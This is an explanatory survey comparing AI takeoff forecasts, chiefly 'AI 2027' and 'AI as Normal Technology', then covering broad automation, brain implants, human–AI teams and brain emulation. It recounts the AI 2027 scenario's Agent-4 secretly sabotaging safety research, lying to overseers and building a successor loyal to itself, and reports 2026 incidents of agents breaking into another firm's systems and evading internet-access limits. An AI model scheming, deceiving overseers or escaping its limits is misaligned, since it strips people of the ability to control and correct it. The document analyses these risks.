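If AI becomes better than people at judging research ideas, an AI company could leave nearly all its research to AI. Two detailed accounts from April 2025 differ on how soon that will happen and how large its effects would be. In "AI 2027", superintelligence arrives within a year of AI taking over programming. In "AI as Normal Technology", AI spreads through the economy over decades, as electricity did, and people stay in charge of it.

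The first account, the AI Futures Project's *AI 2027*, is a month-by-month story by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, the forecaster Eli Lifland, the blogger Scott Alexander and two colleagues. It follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, and its Chinese rival, DeepCent.

In the AI 2027 scenario, in March 2027 OpenBrain develops Agent-3, which programs better than any human. The company runs 200,000 copies, equivalent to 50,000 of the best human programmers working at 30 times their normal speed. Yet its algorithms improve only four times as fast as they would without AI, because the company still has to wait for experiments and decide which ones to run.

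By June the speed-up is tenfold, so OpenBrain makes about a year of algorithmic progress every month. But about half of past progress came from growth in compute, which continues at its usual rate, so AI as a whole improves only about five times as fast. In September the company has 300,000 copies of Agent-4, each better at AI research than any human and running at about 50 times human thinking speed. Algorithmic progress is now 50 times as fast, limited mainly by compute for experiments.

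### From 118 years to ten months

In *Takeoff Forecast*, Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025) explain where such speeds come from. For each stage, they estimate how long humans alone would take to reach the next one on fixed hardware. They then estimate how many times faster AI would make the work, and let this speed-up rise gradually from one stage to the next. The table's fourth column is a simplified calculation from their central values.

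| Stage | Speed-up in software progress | Time to next stage, humans alone | Time to next stage, with AI | Date in the story |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder: matches the best programmers, but faster and cheaper | 5 | 4 years | 4.8 months | March 2027 |
| Superhuman AI researcher: the same for all AI research | 25 | 19 years | 3.6 months | August 2027 |
| Superintelligent AI researcher: vastly better than the best human researcher | 250 | 95 years | 1.9 months | November 2027 |
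| Superintelligence: vastly better than the best human at every cognitive task | 2,000 | | | December 2027 |

In total, 118 years of human research take about ten months. Each step would take humans about five times as long as the one before, but from the second stage on, the speed-up grows by an even larger factor. If it grew only fourfold at every stage, each step would take longer than the last, and all the steps together would take about 19 months.

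The estimates for the first step are the most detailed. Kokotajlo and Lifland give a 15 percent chance that the first superhuman coder will already be a superhuman researcher. Otherwise, people might need one to four years to build new training exercises, or two to fifteen years if the missing skills require much more compute or a scientific discovery.

The later steps are far less certain. For the last step, the 80 percent range runs from 2.4 to a million years of human work. Even if a superhuman coder arrived in March 2027, superintelligence could come as early as June of that year or after 2100. Kokotajlo and Lifland acknowledge that the forecast relies substantially on intuition because there is too little evidence to extrapolate conclusively.

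### The two endings

In the story, OpenBrain's safety team finds signs that Agent-4 is secretly sabotaging research that might expose its real goals. Somebody leaks the team's memo to the press in October 2027. With DeepCent only two months behind, a committee of company and government representatives has to decide whether to keep using the system.

In the first ending of AI Futures Project's scenario, the committee votes 6–4 to continue. Agent-4 then designs a successor, Agent-5, that is loyal to Agent-4 rather than to the company. Agent-5 becomes a trusted adviser to the American government, and by the end of 2027 people have probably lost their last chance to stay in control. A year later, new AI-managed industrial zones produce a million robots a month. Second Thoughts' *When Decades Become Days* notes that the scenario may end in human extinction by 2030.

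In the second ending, the vote is 6–4 to slow down. OpenBrain cuts the link through which copies of Agent-4 share memories, questions them separately and catches them lying when their answers conflict. It then shuts the system down and builds Safer-1, which has to reason in readable English. The safer system speeds up research only 20-fold, compared with 70-fold for Agent-4. But the American government forces OpenBrain's domestic rivals to sell it most of their compute, and by February 2028 a safer successor speeds up research 200-fold.

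Even in this ending, Alexander expects a small group of technology executives and government officials to rule in a kind of "technofeudalism", as he writes in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*. In *Thoughts on AI 2027* (2025), a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky co-founded, praises the scenario but considers only the first ending realistic, and finds the second full of "wildly optimistic miracles".

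### A curve that reaches infinity

The ten months begin only once a superhuman coder exists. In *Timelines Forecast*, Lifland and Jurkovic (2025) used two methods to estimate when that would happen. The simpler one extends the trend in METR's time horizons from 15 minutes at an 80 percent success rate in March 2025, with an initial doubling time of 4.5 months. Lifland thought a superhuman coder would need a horizon of ten years on METR's kind of task, while Jurkovic thought six weeks would be enough.

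Both gave a 40 to 45 percent probability to super-exponential growth, in which each doubling takes 10 percent less time than the last. At 2,000 working hours a year, going from 15 minutes to ten years takes about 16 doublings. Without counting any help from AI, those doublings would take just over six years at a steady rate, but just over three if they get shorter.

The most thorough criticism came from titotal, a pseudonymous computational physicist. *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models* showed that the shrinking doublings add up to 45 months, whatever the starting horizon. The curve has a mathematical singularity, like Ord's series of ever faster chips. Starting AI at a horizon of 15 nanoseconds would delay its reaching ten years by only eight months. When a Reddit user made that change in the team's own simulation, the most likely date for a superhuman coder was still 2026,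 although the median moved to 2035.

titotal also fitted two different super-exponential curves to METR's data about equally well. By 2030, one had become infinite and the other had reached a horizon of only a few months. In the second method, the team described fitting a curve to scores on a set of AI research tasks called RE-Bench, but its simulation used dates that the forecasters had chosen themselves. Lifland agreed with some of the criticisms and promised to correct the description. The team later reported a programming error that had exaggerated how much AI would speed up research before the superhuman coder arrived, which shifted the model's median by about nine months.

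These faults remove most of the calculation's support for 2027, but they don't show that the date is wrong. The forecasters had not relied on the models alone. Lifland's overall median was 2030 and Jurkovic's was 2028, while a group of professional forecasters gave 2033. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland explains that 2027 was close to the most likely single year. The most likely year can come well before the median when the forecast has a long tail of later dates. Alexander suggested reading the story as an 80th-percentile fast scenario.

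*AI 2027 is a bet against Amdahl's law* raises another objection, that bottlenecks could slow the later stages, which is the same kind of limit Thorstad describes. In the discussion, one participant was startled to hear that a superhuman AI researcher might have to beat people at basically everything except vision. If so, few tasks would still need a human once that stage began, but reaching it would be much harder, and the estimate that this would take four years of human work may be too low.

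### Later dates, then earlier ones

The AI Futures Project replaced its model in December 2025. The new *AI Futures Model* (2025) puts full automation of programming about three to five years later than the old model did, in large part because the forecasters expected less help from AI before that point. It also uses a new milestone, the *automated coder*, which exists when a leading company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for programming.

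Three months later the forecast dates moved earlier again. Kokotajlo's median for an automated coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, according to AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). Lifland's moved from early 2032 to mid-2030, according to AI Productivity's *AI Timeline Forecasters Just Moved Their Predictions 1.5 Years Closer* (2026). One reason was METR's revised set of tasks. In August 2026 AI Futures Project shortened its forecasts slightly again and expressed somewhat more confidence in them.

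Writing for AI Futures Project, Lifland attributes much of the remaining difference between his forecast and Kokotajlo's to intuition. He says Kokotajlo feels that progress in coding agents points to 2027 or 2028, while he himself feels that it will take longer.

The team also compared actual progress with the scenario, putting it first at about 65 percent of the scenario's pace and later at about 75 percent. In the scenario, a superhuman coder arrives 23 months after publication. At 65 percent of that pace, it would arrive around March 2028, and at 75 percent, around November 2027. These dates assume that the ratio stays the same, although the scenario's own pace increases as AI takes over more of the research.

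*AI 2027* assumes that OpenBrain is well ahead of its American competitors, but real companies have stayed much closer together. AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026) therefore describes a new scenario in which two American rivals are only a month behind. That would make it even harder for the leader to decide to slow down.

### Invention, products and wide use

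In *AI as Normal Technology*, the computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor take the opposite view. By "normal" they mean that AI will remain a tool and that its largest effects will take decades to appear. They still consider AI important, and put it in the same class as electricity and the internet.

*AI as Normal Technology* distinguishes the invention of new methods, the development of useful products, and *diffusion*, the spread of those products through the economy. In Narayanan's example from programming, language models are the invention and an AI code editor is the product. In early adoption, individuals use the editor to make simple apps. Software tailored closely to each person would come only later, once people had adapted to what the technology makes possible.

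Each step has its own source of delay. New methods require experiments, and researchers tend to crowd around popular ideas. Products require reliability, which is often much harder to achieve than an impressive test result. Passing a bar exam doesn't show that a model can do a lawyer's daily work. Diffusion is slowest where mistakes are dangerous. Narayanan and Kapoor cite a program for predicting sepsis that seemed accurate in its developer's tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals.

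Organisations also have to change before they benefit from a new technology. Factories gained little from electric motors until their owners rearranged buildings and work around them, which took decades. Cheaper motors would not have removed this delay, and Narayanan and Kapoor expect better AI models to do just as little to remove some of the obstacles to AI adoption.

*AI as Normal Technology* rejects the idea of a single scale on which AI passes humans and continues upward, and calls superintelligence "incoherent as usually conceptualized". It focuses on power, meaning the ability to change the world, which humans have gained mainly through tools and institutions, with little change in their brains. In its view, AI would add to human power, so the proper comparison is between machines and people who also use machines. The paper argues that few important tasks resemble chess, where human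 limits are so severe that a computer can far outperform everyone.

This is a good objection to drawing conclusions from one intelligence score, but it doesn't rule out the feedback loop. As Chalmers noted, an explosion needs only some ability that amplifies itself and improves other abilities as it grows. Skill at AI research might be enough, even if there are many other kinds of intelligence.

Narayanan and Kapoor expect more and more human work to consist of controlling AI. People would move to deciding what a system should do, monitoring it and checking the results, much as industrial workers moved from using their muscles to running machines. That fits current practice at OpenAI, where researchers have had to intervene in over half of the successful longer tasks. In the first ending of *AI 2027*, however, control fails because people rely on AI to check other AI's work. So the disagreement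 is partly about whether supervision can keep up with more capable systems.

### Where slow diffusion matters

In later essays, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that no threshold of capability will bring sudden effects (*AGI is not a milestone*) and ask whether AI could increase research output without increasing progress (*Could AI slow science?*). Interest in the original essay surged after OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, probably in part because the model disappointed people. That September, they replied in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* that anyone persuaded for this reason may have misunderstood their thesis, because it does not depend on a single release. For the same reason, one impressive model cannot refute it, and how quickly organisations change is a much better test.

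Alexander replied in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, arguing that people already adopt AI much faster than earlier technologies, often without waiting for their employers. A 2026 reply makes many of the same points with newer evidence. In *AI is Not Normal Technology*, oliviahelens suspects that the original essay is popular mainly because people would like it to be true, though that would not make it wrong.

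The view Farrell and Shalizi take in *AI as Social Technology* (2026) is closer to Narayanan and Kapoor's. They compare visions of AI sweeping away human institutions to alchemy, with AI as the philosopher's stone.

The strongest reply is that slow diffusion does little to hold back research inside one company. OpenBrain uses its best systems internally and doesn't need hospitals or factories to adopt them. Slow product development and adoption could reduce the money available for compute, but much of the acceleration might already have happened by then. Diffusion matters far more to the second half of the story, in which robots transform industry within a year, and the history of electricity is good evidence against that part of *AI 2027*.

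### Automation of the whole economy

The researchers Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett argue in Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* that AI will change the economy mainly by doing ordinary work. They reject both the slow transformation and the idea that AI research will lead the way. *Will explosive growth stem primarily from AI R&D* summarises their argument that research and development contributed only about a fifth of past growth in labour productivity. Other factors, such as more machines and equipment per worker, also raise output.

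Their other argument is that research is harder to automate than it seems. A researcher has to pursue goals over long periods, keep track of a lot of context and work with more than text. *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* concludes that AI able to do all this could also do most other jobs. Companies would earn far more by selling it to the whole economy than by using it only for research.

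Broad automation could lead to enormous growth without an intelligence explosion. In *AGI is Still 30 Years Away*, Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu expect the economy to double every year or two, or grow by 41 to 100 percent a year, but not before 2045. They later co-founded Mechanize, a company that aims to automate all work. Barnett agrees about broad automation but expects a transformation in 10 to 15 years, while Erdil expects it in 30 to 35 or more, according to *Summary of Epoch's AI timelines podcast*.

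Past growth is a weak guide here, because AI research could produce a small share of the value itself and still cause acceleration by creating the systems that automate everything else. It is also uncertain whether research will be automated before most other work. At Anthropic, Claude already leads about a quarter of AI research and development, which suggests that research may be ahead. But Erdil and Barnett's argument concerns complete automation, which no company has come close to.

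### Evidence from 2026

*AI 2027*'s forecast of research speed has held up better than its critics might have expected. METR's estimate implies that AI has made Anthropic's models improve about 1.8 times as fast as they would have without it. If half of progress comes from compute and AI speeds up only the other half, algorithms must be improving about 2.6 times as fast. In *AI 2027*, the fictional company OpenBrain reaches a two- to threefold speed-up shortly before it develops a superhuman coder. But METR's estimate is uncertain and covers only one company.

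Revenue has also grown quickly. Anthropic's annualised revenue had passed $65 billion by the end of July, according to Reuters' *Anthropic revenue run rate tops $65 billion, source says* (2026). This is extraordinary for such a young firm, but less than a tenth of a percent of world output.

Other firms are moving more slowly. On the US Census Bureau's measure, the share of American firms using AI rose from 18 to 22 percent in eight months, according to the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis and the economist Alex Tabarrok. At that rate, AI would take more than four and a half years to reach half of all firms. In *The state of AI in 2026*, the consultancy McKinsey found that 40 percent of companies with revenue above $1 billion were expanding their use of AI agents, up from 27 percent a year earlier. Yet the share of companies that reported any effect on operating profit stayed at 37 percent.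 Narayanan and Kapoor would expect this, since organisations often buy a technology before they know how to profit from it.

Job data mostly point in the same direction. Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen reported in August 2026 that AI had not widely displaced workers. But employment among people aged 22 to 25 in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19 percent below that of their peers. Companies may be hiring fewer beginners while keeping experienced staff, who are better able to supervise AI.

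### When people interrupt the loop

Both accounts assume that people will make important choices about AI, and AI companies made some in the summer of 2026. In July, during a security test, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI paused part of its reinforcement learning for two weeks and delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). Anthropic halted outside tests of its models' hacking abilities and paused some riskier training for several weeks.

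OpenAI stopped again in September, after an agent in training got around limits on its internet access. This time it announced a pause in other training and tool use for its most capable models. The same month, Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, called on companies in *We Must Pace the Frontier* to coordinate the speed of progress and let outside evaluators work inside them. Altman agreed that the industry needed to pace itself. In July, the *AI 2027* team had already called for an international "verified slowdown". Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that they want to spread the development of superintelligence over perhaps a decade instead of a single year.

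So people can interrupt the loop, even during a race. Chalmers had considered a lack of will the most likely obstacle to a singularity, but the interruptions of 2026 were short, and OpenAI released another model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. The interruptions also followed incidents that people had noticed, whereas Agent-4 in AI 2027 hides what it is doing. A pause during an explosion would also sacrifice more progress. By September 2027 in the scenario, OpenBrain makes almost two years of ordinary algorithmic progress every two weeks, so a company that feared its rivals would find it much harder to stop.

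### Forecasts that measure different things

Forecasts range over decades partly because they refer to different events. An automated coder could arrive long before AI transforms the economy.

| Forecaster | Event | Central estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo, early 2026 | Automated coder | Mid-2028 |
| Lifland, early 2026 | Automated coder | Mid-2030 |
| Barnett | AI drives rapid economic growth | In 10 to 15 years |
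| Erdil | AI drives rapid economic growth | In 30 to 35 years or more |
| Forecasting Research Institute's experts, 2026 | Artificial general intelligence, if it arrives before 2100 | 2050 |

The last forecast comes from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). Its demanding definition requires AI to outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. *Superforecasters*, people with exceptional forecasting records, gave a median of 2047 on the same condition.

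The date assumes that such AI will arrive before 2100, which makes it sound earlier than it is. The experts' median probability of that was 80 percent, so someone who held both median views would give such AI about a 40 percent chance of arriving by 2050, and a 50 percent chance only by some years later. But the institute believes that its median expert has substantially underestimated recent progress on benchmarks, which is a reason to take somewhat earlier dates seriously.

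## Joining brains to machines: implants and human–AI teams

If AI comes to outperform most professionals, some people hope to keep up by joining with it. Chalmers called this integration and preferred it to his other three outcomes. Supporters disagree about what the human part would contribute, and not all of them expect the merger to last.

### Symbiosis, a larger cortex and a faster connection

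In *Man-Computer Symbiosis*, the psychologist J. C. R. Licklider (1960) made an early and detailed case for a partnership between people and computers. He expected people to set goals, ask questions and judge results, while computers calculated, plotted graphs and tested hypotheses against data. When he kept a record of his work in 1957, he found that about 85 percent of his "thinking" time went on getting into a position to think. If a computer had done all of that preparation instantly, he could have worked almost seven times as fast.

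Licklider conceded that machines alone would probably dominate thinking in the distant future, and presented symbiosis as a long interim before then. One study group had estimated that machines would not do much thinking of military significance on their own until 1980. That estimate left about 15 years to use the partnership, though Licklider added that the 15 might be 10 or 500.

Kurzweil wants to enlarge the brain. In an interview with Fortune (2013), he predicted that computerised devices the size of blood cells would enter the brain through the bloodstream in the 2030s and connect it to the cloud. He says the neocortex, the brain's outer layer, has 300 million pattern recognisers, and the cloud would supply more. Nobody has yet put one of these devices in a human brain.

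Elon Musk founded the implant company Neuralink in 2016. In *The Merge*, Vance reports that Musk thinks humans and machines may become one. Musk says that people have a "bandwidth problem" because fingers are too slow for communicating with a computer, and that a faster connection would let people live in symbiosis with AI.

### How an implant decodes a movement

A *brain–computer interface* records from or stimulates the brain and exchanges signals with a computer. The most precise ones use fine electrodes close to individual neurons, where they can pick up *spikes*, the brief changes in voltage that neurons produce when they fire. Many paralysed people still produce spikes in the motor cortex when they try to move, although the signals no longer reach their muscles.

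A program called a *decoder* turns the spikes into commands. Engineers first ask the person to attempt known movements and record how often each neuron fires. Suppose one neuron fires 20 times a second at rest, 30 times when the person tries to move a cursor quickly to the right, and 10 times when they try to move it quickly to the left. If the neuron later fires 25 times a second, the decoder moves the cursor right at half that speed. A single neuron's firing is too noisy to rely on, so real decoders combine signals from many neurons.

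For speech, surgeons place the electrodes in areas that control the lips, tongue and larynx. A neural network estimates which sounds the person is trying to make, and a language model chooses the most likely words. Some of the accuracy comes from the predictability of language, so an uncommon name is harder to decode than a common phrase.

### Cursor control and speech in 2025 and 2026

Neuralink had 21 participants in January 2026, according to Tesla Mag's *Neuralink*, which collects the company's announcements. It reports that several participants have matched the 8 to 10 bits a second that people reach with an ordinary mouse on the company's cursor test, and that one exceeded 10 in his first week. Others have typed up to 40 words a minute by imagining finger movements. Some of the implant's threads slipped out of place in the first patient, but after changes to the procedure the signal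 was better in 18 of the next 20. Neuralink says its device has caused no serious adverse events.

Scores from different cursor tests are hard to compare. In *Comparison of Point-and-Click Performance Between the Brainfingers BCI and the Mouse*, the mouse reached only 4.8 to 6.4 bits a second. Brainfingers, which requires no surgery, reached 0.3 to 0.5, at most about a tenth of the mouse's rate. The best implant users have matched the mouse's rate.

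The best long-term evidence on speech implants comes from the University of California, Davis. In *Long-term independent use of an intracortical brain–computer interface for speech and cursor control*, Card and colleagues reported in 2025 that a man with ALS, a disease that destroys the nerves controlling movement, had used an implant at home for more than 4,800 hours. He communicated at about 56 words a minute, and in formal tests the system got up to 99 percent of words right.

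*Neuralink подключила ИИ-агента Grok к нейроинтерфейсу для управления компьютером силой мысли* (2026) reports that Neuralink claims a higher speed of 75 words a minute, with a word error rate of 5.8 percent. The company's figures are from one participant's first week of use.

In the same speech trial, engineers spent 72 hours at the home of a participant with ALS and connected the implant to Grok, an AI agent. The participant could silently say "Hey, Neuralink" and describe a task, and Grok then operated the computer. Chip.pl's *Neuralink połączył mózg człowieka ze sztuczną inteligencją. Pacjent zaczął nią sterować* (2026) notes that these features are prototypes tested with one person and Neuralink has published no detailed data on their speed or reliability.

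Rival companies have chosen different compromises between signal quality and how invasive the surgery is. Synchron threads its electrodes through a blood vessel, which avoids opening the skull but keeps them further from the neurons. Precision Neuroscience lays a thin film on the surface of the brain, and in 2025 American regulators cleared it for up to 30 days of use. Paradromics, like Neuralink, puts electrodes into the brain, and it received permission in late 2025 to begin a speech trial.

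Merge Labs, which Sam Altman co-founded, is at a much earlier stage. In January 2026 it announced about $250 million of funding from investors including OpenAI. It plans to use molecules and ultrasound instead of implanted electrodes. Altman wrote in 2017 that a merger of humans and machines was probably humanity's best-case scenario.

### Restoring an ability and exceeding it

All these trials involve people who have lost an ability. For someone who cannot speak, 56 words a minute is a large gain, but a healthy person who already types faster would undergo brain surgery for a slower way to communicate. The results show that implants can bring performance close to normal on some tasks, but they provide little evidence about whether the same devices could raise it above normal.

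Implants that restore lost function are improving quickly. Zheng and Meister (2024) wrote in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* that everyone with a retinal implant had remained legally blind. A year later, Holz and colleagues reported on 32 people who had lost their central vision to a retinal disease and received a newer implant. The implant restored a limited form of central vision, and after twelve months 26 of them could read noticeably smaller letters.

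### Ten bits a second

Zheng and Meister argue that Musk has misunderstood what limits people. They measure the information in human behaviour by counting the outcomes a person can choose between in a given time. A choice between two equally likely outcomes is one bit, and a choice between 1,024 is ten bits. An expert typist produces about ten characters a second. English is so predictable that each character carries only about one bit, so the typist's rate is about ten bits a second. How hard the typist strikes each key does not count, because it does not change the text.

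Applied to implants, the same method gives these rates, before any deduction for errors.

| Activity | Words a minute | Bits a second |
|---|---|---|
| Handwriting decoded from an implant, 2021 | 18 | 1.5 |
| Speech implant at home, 2025 | 56 | 4.7 |
| Neuralink speech implant, 2026 | 75 | 6.3 |
| Expert typist | 120 | 10 |
| Recommended pace for a spoken presentation | 160 | 13 |

People are about as slow at taking in information as they are at expressing it, which is evidence against a reply Musk might make, that fingers and tongues limit people to 10 bits a second. A champion who solved a Rubik's cube blindfolded first studied it for about 5.5 seconds. The cube has about 2⁶⁵ possible arrangements, so he took in 65 bits at about 12 bits a second. In memory contests, people who memorise a shuffled pack of cards reach about 18 bits a second.

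The senses take in around a billion bits a second, and Zheng and Meister cannot explain why so little of this reaches behaviour. They call the feeling of a much faster inner life "the Musk illusion". People could do any of a thousand things in the next second, so they feel as if they could do them all at once, but they can do only one at a time. If this is right, Musk would communicate through an implant at about the speed of a telephone call.

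### The dispute over the estimate

The figure of 10 bits a second is only an order of magnitude. Zheng and Meister list rates from about 5 to 50, all far slower than a computer connection. For speech alone, their method gives 13, *Leverage Laws* (2026) uses about 20, and a study of 17 languages found 39. The last figure is higher partly because the study measured how predictable each syllable is from the one before, while the estimate of one bit per character also uses longer context.

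A more serious objection is that the limit applies to deliberate thought but not to the unconscious control of movement. The neuroscientists Sauerbrei and Pruszynski, who raise this objection, think such control carries most of a person's information (reported in Xie and Alanwar, 2026, *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?*). Someone who trips and recovers, for example, makes many fast corrections without choosing them. But Sauerbrei told The New York Times (2024) that he found the argument for the limit "pretty airtight" when applied to conscious tasks, which are the ones that matter for keeping up with AI in research or planning.

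In *The Speed of Human Thought, and Its Implications for Brain-Computer Interfaces*, Angle defends implants that record large amounts of data. He runs Paradromics, so he has a commercial interest in them. He compares an implant to a speed camera, which needs a detailed picture even though a number plate contains only a few characters. He also argues that people want to see and move for themselves, and that having a computer describe the Grand Canyon or a robot play golf on command is a poor substitute. Both points are convincing for patients, but neither implies that more electrodes would make a person think faster.

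Jiang (2026), in *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?*, explains why the gains may shrink. An implant can record a huge number of signals, but a decoder can interpret only some of them, and only a few of those are things the person has chosen to say. A better decoder may also pick up words the person considered and rejected, so the user still has to confirm the message. Jiang admits that all existing measurements come from people using their natural bodies, which leaves open whether there is a faster stream of thought inside, though no experiment has yet found one.

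The estimate is a weaker objection to Kurzweil. It measures behaviour, but the parts of a brain exchange far more than 10 bits a second. An artificial cortex connected to them would not have to communicate through words or movements. The difficulty is translating signals between the brain and the new part. Jiang gives the example of copying a pianist's brain activity into someone else. The pattern would have to suit the second person's hands, muscles and past experience, which differ from the pianist's.

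### The time it takes to read the answer

A person who works with AI also has to understand what it produces. The formula in *Leverage Laws* divides the amount of information sent in each direction by the speed in that direction, then adds the two times. If a person types 2,000 bits of instructions at 10 bits a second and reads a 10,000-bit reply at 30 bits a second, the exchange takes almost nine minutes. An implant that made the person's output instantaneous would save just over three minutes, because the reading would take as long as before.

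The mismatch is much larger at the scale of an AI company. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI alone can generate about 10 trillion tokens a day. About 65 million people would have to read for eight hours a day to keep up, assuming a normal reading speed of 238 words a minute and three quarters of a word per token.

People can still matter at a low data rate, just as a manager can redirect a whole company with one short sentence. In the Grok demonstration, the participant makes a brief request and the agent does the rest. If people can steer AI with so few bits, faster implants matter less. The value of a merger then depends on how good human judgement is compared with the machine's, which researchers can test without surgery.

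### When people and AI work together

The largest review of such tests, *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), combined 370 results from 106 experiments. It is now mainly of historical interest because it covers experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. The review expressed each difference in standard deviations, a measure of how much results vary, to make different tasks comparable.

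Teams of people and AI did better than people alone (an effect size of 0.64) but worse than whichever of the two was better alone (−0.23). Teams outperformed people alone when people were better than the AI (0.46), but did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (−0.54). They tended to fall short of the better of the two when making decisions and did better on creative tasks, though only about a tenth of the results concerned the latter.

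Trials with language models have found similar problems. In a 2024 trial by Goh and colleagues, 50 doctors diagnosed written cases. Those who could use GPT-4 had a median score of 76 percent, compared with 74 percent for the others, while GPT-4 alone scored 92 percent. In a 2025 study, *Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions*, Bean and colleagues gave medical scenarios to 1,298 members of the British public. The models alone named a relevant condition in 94.9 percent of cases, but people using them did so in less than 34.5 percent, no better than people without them. Many users left out important details or overlooked the right suggestion.

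The results for creative work are more encouraging. In *The Cybernetic Teammate*, also from 2025, Dell'Acqua and colleagues had 776 professionals at Procter & Gamble develop ideas for new products. Individuals with AI did about as well as pairs without it. The experiment had no AI-only group, so it cannot show how much the people added.

### What happened in chess

Chess shows how a human partner's contribution can disappear as the machine improves. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. A year later Kasparov played a match in which both players could consult a computer. In 2005 two amateurs with three ordinary computers won an online tournament against teams that included grandmasters. The amateurs were skilled at deciding what the computers should examine and which computer to trust. For some years, people cited their win as proof that humans and machines together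 would remain stronger than either alone.

Chess programs then became so strong that overruling them was usually a mistake. Suppose a program chooses the wrong move in 50 of 1,000 positions. Its human partner corrects 20 of these but also overrules 1 percent of the good moves, spoiling about 10. The team gains about 10 good moves overall. If a better program makes only five mistakes, an equally skilled partner corrects two and still spoils about 10, so the team loses about eight good moves and would do better if the partner never interfered.

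In correspondence chess, where players may use programs, nearly all games between the strongest players now end in draws. The players still choose which lines to analyse, but that choice rarely decides a game.

Chess has fixed rules and an undisputed goal. In research or politics, people also decide what is worth doing, which Licklider considered their main contribution. Even if a machine predicted their wishes well, people would still have a reason to make some of those decisions themselves. That could preserve a role for them even if they no longer improved the work, as long as they kept the power to insist on that role.

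### Extended minds and replaced brains

Some philosophers think that humans have already begun to merge with machines. In *The Extended Mind* (1998), Andy Clark and David Chalmers imagined Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease and writes everything he needs to know in a notebook. To visit a museum, he looks up the address, while a woman named Inga remembers it. They argued that the notebook does for Otto what memory does for Inga, so it should count as part of his mind. Clark has since argued that people are "natural-born cyborgs" who have always used tools to think.

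Fred Adams and Kenneth Aizawa replied that something can help a person think without being part of the person's mind. AI also differs from Otto's notebook, which he wrote himself and trusts without checking. A language model can be wrong, and its owner can change it overnight. Even if Clark is right, his argument does not show that people will keep up with AI. A beginner who copies a chess program's moves will beat any grandmaster but is no better at chess, whether or not we call the program part of the beginner's mind.

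The philosopher Susan Schneider fears that a deeper merger could kill the person it is meant to improve. In *Artificial You* (2019), she points out that nobody knows whether a chip can support consciousness. If it cannot, someone who replaced enough of their brain with chips would lose all experience, perhaps while still behaving normally. Even if it can, the changes might be so great that the original person would cease to exist and a different person would replace them. People do survive large changes, such as growing up, but philosophers have no widely accepted theory of personal identity that settles how much change a person can survive.

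Current implants leave the brain in place, so Schneider's worry hardly applies to them. It applies much more to the future that Kurzweil expects, according to Noema, in which human thinking is mostly nonbiological. An addition small enough to leave the person clearly intact would probably not keep up with machines that go on improving. If it were large enough to keep up, it would do nearly all the thinking, so it is doubtful that the human would be keeping pace.

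## Running human minds on computers: brain emulation

*Brain emulation* would go further than any implant and replace a person's brain with a computer model detailed enough to behave as that brain would. Once one such model was running, firms could copy it, speed it up and put millions of copies to work, so an explosion could happen without any mind more intelligent than a human's.

### Scan, interpret, simulate

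The best-known plan comes from Sandberg and Bostrom (2008), in *Whole Brain Emulation*, a roadmap that grew out of a workshop in Oxford. It has three steps:

1. *Scan.* Technicians preserve a brain chemically, cut it into extremely thin slices and photograph each slice through a microscope that can show individual synapses, the connections between neurons.
2. *Interpret.* Software traces every neuron from slice to slice, finds its synapses and estimates how it responds to signals.
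3. *Simulate.* A computer calculates how all the neurons affect each other from moment to moment. It also simulates a body and surroundings, so that the brain has something to sense and control.

Sandberg and Bostrom argue that to emulate a brain, it is enough to know its parts, their connections and the rules by which each part responds to its neighbours, without understanding how the brain produces thought. Similarly, programmers can run an old computer game on a new machine by imitating the old chips, even if they have never read the game's code.

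Imitating a person's behaviour is much easier than emulating their brain, but the result is different. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons et al., 2025) gives the example of a language model trained on someone's diary. The model might copy the writer's style well, but if asked about a childhood event that the diary leaves out, it would probably make up an answer. An emulation would either remember the event or say that it didn't.

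Emulation works only if there is a level below which the brain's details can be ignored. A programmer can think in ones and zeros and ignore a computer's electric currents, but turbulent water has no such level because its smallest eddies affect the largest. If the brain is like turbulent water, emulation is probably infeasible. Most workshop participants thought the necessary level of detail was somewhere between the firing of neurons and the concentrations of chemicals inside them. The table gives Sandberg and Bostrom's estimates for running one human brain at normal speed.

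| What the model tracks | Calculations per second | Memory in terabytes | When $1 million buys the processing power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons, their firing and their connections | 10¹⁸ | 8,000 | 2019 to 2042 |
| Also voltages and currents within each neuron | 10²² | 10,000 | 2033 to 2068 |
| Also concentrations of chemicals | 10²⁵ | 1 million | 2044 to 2087 |
| Every molecule | 10⁴³ | 310 trillion | 2111 to 2201 |

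The earlier dates come from extending the price trend of supercomputers, and the later dates come from extending the price trend of ordinary computers. The earliest date has proved wrong. Frontier, the first machine on the public ranking of supercomputers to pass 10¹⁸ calculations per second, did so in 2022 and cost about $600 million. But a tenfold error in the estimates changes the dates by only about five years, so the level of detail an emulation needs matters far more than the exact number of synapses.

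### Flies, mice and rats

In 2024 scientists published the complete wiring map, or *connectome*, of an adult fruit fly's brain, which has about 140,000 neurons and more than 50 million synapses. Software did most of the tracing, but correcting its mistakes still took 33 person-years.

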